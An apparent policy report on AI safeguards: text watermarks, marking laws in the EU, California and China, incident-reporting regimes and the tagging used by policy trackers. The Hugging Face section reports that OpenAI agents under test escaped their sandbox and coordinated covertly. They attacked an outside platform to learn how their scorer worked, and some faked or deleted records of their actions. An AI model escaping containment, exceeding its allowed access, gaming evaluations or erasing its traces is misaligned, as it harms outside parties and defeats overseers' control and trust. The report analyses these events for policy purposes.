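z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the typical size of a random fluctuation.

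Suppose a text has 200 tokens, 130 of them green, and γ is 0.5. Chance alone would give about 100, so the surplus is 30. The typical fluctuation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, a threshold that in theory about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed.

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text, on average | 200 | 100 | 0 |
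| The example above | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| Marked text in the Maryland tests, on average | 200 | 159.5 | 8.4 |
| A short text with nearly the same green share as the example | 50 | 33 | 2.3 |

The last row shows why short texts are a problem. About two-thirds of the tokens are green, as in the example, but 50 tokens are too few to rule out chance.

In the Maryland tests, the detector caught 98.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens. Most of those it missed were very predictable, often because the model was repeating memorised text. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues left out the most predictable quarter of the texts, the detector caught all the rest.

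The false-alarm rate is less certain than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that unmarked text behaves like a series of coin tosses. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the test's real false-alarm rate was consistently higher than the theoretical one. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) also found that scores for unmarked text don't quite follow the expected curve. One cause is repetition. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name many times gains a green token each time. A detector can avoid this by counting each pair once. Anyone who plans to accuse a student because of a watermark should want a false-alarm rate measured on real essays. Even at the theoretical rate, a million honest essays would produce about 30 accusations.

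### SynthID

Google DeepMind's SynthID is a family of watermarks for images, audio, video and text. Its text version works differently from the green and red sets. The model draws several candidate tokens from its usual probabilities, and a secret key determines which one wins a small knockout tournament. The key replaces the random number that would otherwise select the token, so on average no token becomes more likely. A detector with the key can check whether the chosen tokens match the key more often than they would by chance.

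By May 2026 SynthID had marked more than 100 billion pieces of content, according to Google DeepMind (2026). That figure shows how widely Google uses it, but not how many marks a detector could still read after people edited and reposted the content. Other developers have adopted SynthID too, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID's text method in Claude.

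There is good evidence that SynthID leaves text quality unchanged. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a live test in which Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of other users. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference.

Detection works less well. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's own tests show editing can weaken its text watermark. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations" and offers the detector to researchers first. For images, the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, notes that people online have built tools they claim can remove SynthID marks.

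A mark can also mislead when the detector works perfectly. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, even if a person wrote the original. Whether proofread text triggers the detector depends on how much Claude rewrites. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic that proofread text might trigger it, and Anthropic explained two days later that a few corrected commas will probably leave too little to detect. For both translation and proofreading, a detection shows only that Claude was probably involved.

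### Which came first

For images, companies mostly acted before Western governments required them to. C2PA dates from 2021 and SynthID from August 2023. OpenAI began adding C2PA records to its images in 2024. Meta's approach to labelling AI content on its platforms dates from February 2024, according to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). In the White House commitments of 2023 and the Munich accord of 2024, developers also promised to mark content.

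Companies moved before regulators in the US and Europe, but not in China. China's rules on "deep synthesis" took effect in January 2023, seven months before Google launched SynthID, and required providers to mark AI-generated content.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a text watermark in 2022, while he was working at OpenAI, and Google was using one in Gemini by 2024. But Anthropic didn't announce a watermark for Claude's text until August 2026, and OpenAI didn't announce one for ChatGPT's until that October. Both companies give the EU's AI Act as the reason.

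### Rules in the EU, California and China

The three main sets of rules overlap a good deal, though they place the duties on different companies:

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Content | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |
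| Hidden mark | Developers must add one | Developers with over a million monthly users must add one | Providers must add one to the metadata |
| Visible label | Whoever publishes deepfakes or certain texts must add one | Developers must offer users the option | Providers must add one where content could mislead the public |
| Platforms | No direct duty to label | Large platforms must detect marks and show them to users from 1 January 2027 | Must check for marks and label what they find |

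#### The EU

Systems already on the EU market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. This delay was a compromise between the six months the European Commission had proposed and the three the European Parliament had proposed, according to the law firm William Fry (2026). Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land (2026).

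The Act only requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) adds the details. It concludes that no single method meets all four requirements for most content, so developers who sign the code must use both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark for images, audio and video. Plain text needs only a watermark, and passages of up to 200 tokens are exempt.

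Signatories must also offer a free detector. They may restrict the plain-text detector to verified experts, such as journalists, regulators and researchers, because its results are less reliable. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors work together in some way, so that people don't have to try each company's tool in turn.

The code had 266 signatories by 18 November, 103 of them in the section for developers, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta signed although it had refused to sign the EU's other code, which covers weapons and loss of control. xAI is not on the list. Developers who don't sign must still obey the Act, and they have to prove to regulators that their own methods are good enough.

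#### California

California's legislature passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. An amendment signed in October 2025 postponed the act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). National Law Review explains that the new date was meant to match the EU's.

Developers also have to give users a free tool that checks whether the developer's own system made or altered a file. The amendment extended the act to large platforms and to sites that host AI models for download, starting in January 2027, and to makers of cameras and recorders, starting in 2028. Including camera makers matters because a camera's signature can prove that a photo is genuine, whatever AI developers do.

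#### China

China's current measures, which the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued in March 2025, build on the 2023 rules. They give platforms the largest role of the three. A platform must label a post as AI-generated if it finds a hidden mark. If it finds no mark but the user declares the post AI-made, it labels the post as possibly generated. If the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the post as suspected. Providers may supply content without a visible label when a user asks for this and accepts responsibility, but they must keep a record for at least six months.

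### Documented and possible purposes

The documents mostly cite present harms as the reason for marking AI-generated content. Marking might also help prevent a catastrophe, but a coder needs to know whether anyone adopted it for that reason. The EU code's first recital lists misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. The Maryland researchers had election manipulation, fake news and cheating on coursework in mind, as well as the more technical aim of keeping AI-generated text out of the training data for future models. China's measures refer to the healthy development of AI, people's legal rights and the public interest.

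No frontier safety framework from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI seems to list marking as a mitigation for a catastrophic risk. Google would be the most likely to, since it invented SynthID and has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but the misuse chapter of its Gemini 4 Argon report has no section on manipulation.

Two official documents come closer. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. The promise appears in a list of good practices next to red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". But the commitments don't link marking to any of those threats, and their section on thresholds for severe risks doesn't mention it. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which governments commissioned and Yoshua Bengio chaired, covers catastrophic risks at length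 but discusses watermarks mainly as a response to fake content and the manipulation of public opinion.

The best argument for giving marking a catastrophic-risk label comes from comparing the EU's two codes. The marking code mentions "manipulation at scale", and the code for general-purpose models includes harmful manipulation on its compulsory list of risks. If mass manipulation is a catastrophic risk, then marking was partly designed to reduce one. This reading is fair, but it depends on combining the two documents. The European Commission says the marking rules address deception and manipulation and complement the separate rules for general-purpose models.

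Marking AI output probably does little against the kind of manipulation that worries developers most, because someone who argues with a chatbot about an election already knows that a machine is writing the replies. A watermark is more useful when a campaign posts AI-written comments under human names, but only if the platform can use the right detector and the campaign used a model that marks its text.

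Marking is even less useful against weapons and cyberattacks. An attacker who gets laboratory instructions from a model has no reason to show them to anyone who would check for a mark. Watermarks are also weakest on this sort of material because, as Anthropic explains, they need choices between equally good words, and code and factual passages offer few. Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, so investigators who found it on a harmful text could not use it to trace the text to an account.

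Two other possible purposes are better candidates. During a military crisis, signed footage from a real camera could help a government disprove a fake video of its leader announcing an attack. A watermark might also help investigators recognise messages from an AI agent that was operating without its developer's permission. Both uses are plausible, and the second would be worth testing because developers now run so many agents, but neither is a documented reason for any of the rules above. Marking would therefore count as a dual-goal safeguard only if the coding rule accepted possible purposes. Under a rule that accepts only documented purposes, it is mainly a present-harm safeguard, with manipulation as the one real overlap.

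### Inventor, legislator and platform

Suppose someone in France makes a video with an OpenAI tool and uploads it to YouTube, which shows viewers a label saying that AI made it. PPC Land reports that YouTube applies such labels automatically when it finds C2PA metadata or a SynthID watermark. Several parties could get the credit:

| Who gets the credit | Producer of the label | Effect on the producer pattern, if marking is a present-harm safeguard |
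|---|---|---|
| Whoever invented the method | The C2PA coalition or Google DeepMind | Mostly counts against it |
| Whoever made marking compulsory | The EU | Counts for it |
| Whoever displays the label | YouTube, which Google owns | Counts against it if platforms count as developers |

The first row is oversimplified, because C2PA's six founders include the BBC, a public broadcaster, and none was mainly known as an AI developer in 2021. The inventors of the green and red sets worked at a university. The producer pattern has no obvious place for either group. It also has no place for platforms unless they build AI models, as Google and Meta do.

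Even the legislator's role is hard to isolate. Six independent experts wrote the EU's marking code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, including AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, thinks its passage on richer metadata refers to C2PA's standard. In effect, the EU made an industry invention compulsory, much as California did with frontier safety frameworks.

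The fairest way to assign credit seems to be to ask what would have happened without the law. By that test, companies deserve much of the credit for marking images, since they began well before the duty applied. Some may have been preparing for the AI Act, though, which EU negotiators had agreed on by December 2023. The EU deserves most of the credit for marked text at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The two companies applied the same law differently. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU and lets developers who build on its models opt in. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark by region. An essay that Claude writes for an American student may therefore carry a watermark that no American law requires, and a dataset of US safeguards would list that watermark as a voluntary measure by a developer.

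## Incident reporting

Incident reporting means telling others when an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so, so that they can respond or avoid a repeat. Airlines and hospitals have done it for decades. In AI, the name covers three quite different arrangements:

| | Who reports | To whom | What triggers a report | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The developer | A public authority | An event that meets a definition in the law | Usually within hours or days |
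| Public database | Volunteers, or software that scans the news | Everyone | Press coverage of a harm | Once a story is out |
| Confidential sharing | The developer | Other developers | A flaw or threat that the companies have agreed to share | No public deadline |

A database built from news stories will mostly contain harms that victims or journalists noticed. Companies can warn each other about flaws that no outsider has seen. A legal duty to report covers whichever incidents fit the legislature's definition.

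### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text of the law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm;
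- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

Only the deception clause can work as an early warning. The other three apply after people have been hurt or, for a catastrophic risk, after a loss of more than $1 billion.

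A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report needs only a date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public can't request these reports, but from 2027 the office will produce an anonymised summary each year. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

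New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law but requires faster reporting. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The act's four kinds of incident also closely match California's, according to the summary in the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

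Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. This closes a possible loophole in California, where a company still investigating could argue that it hasn't yet "discovered" anything. Illinois has also passed a frontier model law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

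### One term for two uses in the EU

The EU AI Act uses a single term, "serious incident", for both biased hiring software and the most capable models in the world. It means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
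- serious harm to property or the environment.

There is no minimum number of victims, so one death is enough.

Article 73 of the Act applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The company that provides the system normally has up to 15 days to report an incident to the national authority that supervises the market, but only 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law.

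Article 73 currently applies to very little, because the EU's 2026 omnibus law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is more specific. Developers who sign it have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The cybersecurity deadline has no counterpart in Article 73.

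| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of the most capable models |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | National market authority | EU AI Office |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
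| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Most urgent cases | 24 hours | 24 hours | 2 days | 2 days |
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | In practice, from December 2027 | Since August 2025 |

The definitions differ greatly on harm to a single person. At least eight American states have sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, and the claims include that it coached people to kill themselves (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In the EU, one such death could be a serious incident if the chatbot helped cause it. In California, it would almost certainly not be a critical safety incident, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold.

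A coder could therefore easily label SB 53's reporting duty as a catastrophic-risk safeguard and Article 73 as a present-harm one. Article 55 is a good candidate for a dual-goal label because the EU wrote it for systemic risks, but its definition of a serious incident also covers a single death or a breach of one person's rights. A coder who sorts by the term "serious incident" would probably give Articles 55 and 73 the same label, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

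### What companies tell each other

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as unauthorised access, and worrying new capabilities. The forum concentrates on risks to public safety and national security, so a coder would probably classify the agreement as a catastrophic-risk safeguard that developers produced.

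Companies also share confidential warnings about present harms. In 2023, an industry group called the Tech Coalition launched Lantern, a programme through which platforms including Google and Meta tell each other about accounts that have broken their child safety rules. If someone loses an account on one platform for trying to groom children, other platforms can check whether the same person is active on theirs. But Lantern isn't specifically about AI, so a dataset of AI safeguards would probably leave it out, and developers would then get credit for sharing warnings about weapons but not about child abuse.

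Confidentiality may make a company more willing to admit a flaw, since the admission won't appear in the press. But it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the arrangement works, because the public record would look the same whether a forum member shared every serious flaw within a day or hardly any.

A company's internal incident plan is useful, but unlike these arrangements, it doesn't commit the company to telling anyone else what happened. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it has formal incident response plans, with thresholds for escalation and staff on call. The institute found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind.

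### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a news story, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. The database's *List of taxonomies* describes three labelling schemes that outside contributors supply and remain responsible for. One covers the kind of harm and who suffered it, and another covers the technical failure. The third is the MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy, which is closely related to the list of risks in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues.

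Software assigns the MIT labels. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page showed labels for 988 incidents in July 2026:

| Risk domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| The other two domains | 40 | 4% |

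Of the 261 incidents under system safety, 253 involve AI that didn't work well enough. Only eight fall under the domain's other subcategories, which include systems that pursue their own goals or have dangerous capabilities. A coder who saw only the domain headings might think that more than half of all the incidents had something to do with catastrophic risk, because the first two domains include weapons and loss of control.

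The misuse domain is similar. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 193 incidents, and large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence for another 84. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for only the remaining six. At most 14 of the 988 incidents, or 1.4%, are therefore in the subcategories closest to catastrophic risk.

A coder who labels the database by its contents would call it a present-harm safeguard, whatever its founders intended. But the contents don't show that catastrophic risks are small, because catastrophes are rare by definition and journalists can't report accidents inside a company that keeps quiet about them. Only 22 of the incidents happened before the AI system involved was in use.

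#### How the OECD's monitor labels a story

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect news articles, group them into events and label them. An event is an "incident" if an AI system has contributed to harm, and a "hazard" if it plausibly could. Articles about things like lawsuits and new policies count as "complementary information".

A June 2026 OECD entry, *Meta's AI-Driven Platforms Linked to Scams and Child Harm, Faces Legal Scrutiny*, shows how incident reporting can go wrong. It combines two stories about Meta. In one, American advocacy groups accused the company of letting its advertising system spread scams aimed at older people. In the other, Meta was lobbying for immunity from lawsuits over harm to children.

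The monitor labels the whole entry an incident. Its machine-written explanation is that Meta uses AI to target advertisements, the system failed to prevent the scams, and older people lost money. By this reasoning, a scam would still count as an AI incident if the fraudster wrote the advertisement by hand, because AI was used to target it. That is defensible, but far broader than the idea of AI fraud in Meta's own framework, in which scammers use a model to carry out the fraud.

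The entry links to four articles, two of which the monitor labelled as incidents and two as complementary information. Three of the articles are about the lobbying, but only one of those is labelled an incident. The explanation for that label is that harm to children has already happened and the lobbying is a response to it. The explanation for one of the other two is that the article describes a response to existing concerns and no new harm. The facts are nearly the same, so the difference seems to come from the wording of the articles or from chance.

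The incident label also covers harm of any scale, from a single scam to a disaster that kills thousands. A coder therefore can't translate the OECD's labels into present harm and catastrophic risk.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an isolated environment. The models escaped and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

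METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scoring worked.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to local police before anyone had connected it to OpenAI (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. The intruders accessed five customer datasets, but nobody seems to have been physically hurt.

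It was one of the clearest cases so far of a developer losing control of its models, so one might expect every reporting scheme to cover it:

| Scheme | Does it cover the break-in? | Goal the scheme implies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to California officials | Catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force, and probably not | Catastrophic risk |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, because this wasn't a high-risk system | Present harm |
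| AI Act, Article 55 and the Code | Probably, but lawyers disagree | Both |
| Data-breach laws | Possibly, but the duty would fall on Hugging Face | Present harm |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Probably | Catastrophic risk |
| AI Incident Database | It meets the definition of an incident | Depends on the label |
| OECD monitor | Probably as an incident | Neither |

#### Why California didn't require a report

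At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Since nobody was killed or injured and the losses were presumably far below $1 billion, only the deception clause could have applied.

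SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. METR found that agents had also researched how to fake or delete records of their actions. They succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

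One could therefore reasonably argue that the agents deceived their developer outside the kind of test the law excludes. The best counterargument is that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not to escape OpenAI's supervision. The state could also argue that small-scale fakery doesn't show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". That phrase has no numerical threshold, so careful officials could disagree.

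Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because SB 1047 required reporting when a model acted on its own without a user's request, if the behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed it, but in August 2026 the company proposed widening SB 53 to cover incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

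SB 53 does give the state another way to learn about such risks. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But those summaries cover what might happen, and a developer can write one without describing any particular accident. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

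#### The dispute in Europe

The EU's lower reporting threshold makes a report more likely. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers dispute how far the Act applies.

The Act doesn't apply to research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. If they had run only on the unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it didn't have to file a report. That would be an odd result, because a developer's most capable model is often one it hasn't released yet.

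According to Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), OpenAI has filed at least one serious incident report that the Act may not have required. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on the separate RubyGems security incident. The AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. It judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

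#### How a database would label it

The break-in could reasonably be classified in at least two places in the MIT taxonomy. One is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, which sounds like a catastrophic risk. Another is cyberattacks, but that subcategory belongs to the domain for malicious actors, and no person wanted this attack.

The timing label is just as hard to assign, because the taxonomy counts a system as deployed once end users have it, which fits GPT-5.6 Sol better than the unreleased model. The intent label depends on whose intent matters. OpenAI didn't intend the attack, but the agents chose it to reach their goal, and METR found that they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

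#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and put critical infrastructure at risk. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

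A coder who relied on the Unfair Competition Law's general purpose would classify the lawsuit as consumer protection, a present-harm goal. One who read the complaint would probably choose catastrophic risk, since the complaint is largely about losing control of AI agents. A coder who collected only AI laws would miss both statutes, even though California is using them to respond to an event that its AI law didn't cover.

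The public learned about the break-in because both companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI also invited METR to investigate, but OpenAI limited the scope and could redact non-public information. A coder who credits these disclosures to OpenAI would record a catastrophic-risk safeguard produced by a developer, which supports the producer pattern. SB 53's reporting duty counts against the pattern, but it led to no report in this case.

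Voluntary disclosure can also be incomplete. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If that is correct, the company had not made about two-thirds of the incidents public.

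## How policy trackers decide what to count and how to label it

A policy tracker is a database that collects AI laws, bills, standards or company commitments and labels them by theme. Trackers could help test the producer pattern because each one applies the same rules to hundreds of documents. But most of them exist for other reasons, such as helping companies find the laws they have to follow, and this affects which documents they collect and which labels they use.

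### How a law gets into AGORA

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Purdue University launched the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, or AGORA, in July 2024. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, explain how they built it. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, by the CSET team that maintains the archive, describes the current procedure. California's SB 53 is one of the documents in AGORA, and a law like it goes through five steps:

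1. A screener decides whether it "directly and substantively" addresses AI. The term "artificial intelligence" doesn't have to appear, but a passing mention or a line in the preamble isn't enough.
2. The screener finds the official text and divides it into segments, often one per section.
3. A language model drafts a summary of each segment and of the whole law.
4. An annotator corrects the summaries and decides which of 77 tags apply to each segment.
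5. A second annotator reviews the whole law and discusses any disagreements with the first.

AGORA counts SB 53 as one document, however many sections it has, but splits laws that are too large and varied to include whole. It divides the annual US defence act into several documents because the act is mostly about other subjects but contains scattered provisions on AI. The 147 AI-related laws that CSET analysed, which Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, therefore probably include many pieces of defence acts.

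AGORA's tags fall into five groups: the risk factors a document governs (such as bias), the harms it aims to prevent, its strategy (such as testing or disclosure), the incentives for obeying it, and the sectors it covers. A document can have any number of tags, so coders don't have to break ties as they would if they could choose only one. In May 2024, the median number of tags per document was eight and the maximum was 43.

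AGORA's annotators may consider only operative text, the parts of a law that have practical effect. They ignore preambles and findings, so they infer a law's goal from what it orders rather than from its stated purpose. SB 53 mentions developers' earlier safety frameworks only in its findings, so a researcher who relied on AGORA's tags and its record of who issued each document would credit California, not the developers, with the frameworks.

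Annotators also have to tag each segment without using definitions from elsewhere in the law. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" in one section and relies on the term in others. A section that requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments should therefore get the same tags as if the term were undefined. The tags for the whole law combine those of all its segments, so they would still reflect the deaths mentioned in the definition. But a researcher who counted segments could miss most of the law's concern with catastrophe.

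### No tag for catastrophe

None of AGORA's five groups of tags covers how severe a harm could be, and no tag seems to mean "catastrophic". The harm tags describe kinds of harm, using categories that CSET developed for the AI Incident Database. For example, the tag for physical health and safety covers "death, injury, or a reduction in lifespan". It would apply to a law against engineered pandemics as well as to the example Arnold and colleagues give, a rule that makers of a medical device must test how well it detects lesions in the gut.

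A researcher could get around this by searching the documents' text, which AGORA publishes. A search for "catastrophic" would find SB 53, but it would also find laws about catastrophic floods, and it would miss a law that made laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA if the law didn't use that word. Someone would still have to read the results and choose a threshold.

### What AGORA leaves out

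AGORA generally excludes older laws that apply to AI but aren't about it. For example, it excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include a regulation applying that act to discriminatory AI. By the same rule, the robocall ruling qualifies, but the 1991 telephone law it is based on doesn't. The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule presumably doesn't qualify either.

Arnold and colleagues defend excluding general laws on the grounds that an almost unlimited number of them might bear on AI. That is a good reason for a database that people have to maintain by hand. But many of the excluded laws deal with the present harms of discrimination, fraud and unsafe products, so leaving them out makes governments look less active on present harms than they are.

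AGORA's scope can make finance look neglected. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 684 federal documents from AGORA with the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues. The experts' median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 20% of the documents that cover fraud mention the sector. Hung and colleagues point out that finance is already heavily regulated under broad laws that AGORA leaves out.

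AGORA aims to include every federal AI law and regulation since 2020, whether enacted or only proposed, as well as executive orders. It collects state laws and everything else ad hoc, and these may not be representative, according to its documentation. Major corporate commitments are on a list of next priorities. AGORA includes only written documents, so it leaves out filters, classifiers and other tools unless someone has written a policy about them.

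### When two coders agree

Arnold and colleagues tested their tagging on 21 documents. Two pairs of annotators separately applied all 77 tags to every document, with one person in each pair tagging and the other reviewing. The average agreement score was .83 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Scores for individual tags ranged from .43 to 1.

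Chance matters because two coders who rarely use a label will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. Suppose two people decide which of 100 documents concern catastrophic risk. Both say yes to three documents and no to 91. They disagree on the other six, with each saying yes to three of them. They agree on 94% of the documents, and the usual correction for chance is:

score = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

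Statisticians disagree about how to estimate chance agreement. In Cohen's kappa, the older and better-known statistic, the estimate is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random at their usual rate. Each coder here says yes 6% of the time, so by chance they would both say yes to 0.4% of documents and no to 88.4%. The estimate in AC1 is based on the assumptions that coders guess only on hard cases and that a very rare or very common label produces few of those. Here, that estimate is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 11%.

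| Measure | Chance agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | Not considered | 94% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 11% | .93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 89% | .47 |

The same coding scores excellently on AC1 but only moderately on kappa. AC1 mostly reflects the 91 easy documents that both coders rejected, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know how often AGORA's tags are right overall. Kappa is better suited to testing the producer pattern, because that test depends on the few documents that get the rare catastrophic-risk label. At least one coder applied that label to nine documents, but both applied it to only three. Each coder would still report six catastrophic-risk documents, so anyone who saw only the totals would think they agreed perfectly.

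A test on 21 documents provides very little evidence about the reliability of a tag this rare. A tag that fits 6% of documents would fit about one of the 21. If neither pair used the tag, the two pairs would agree on every document, and the tag would look completely reliable.

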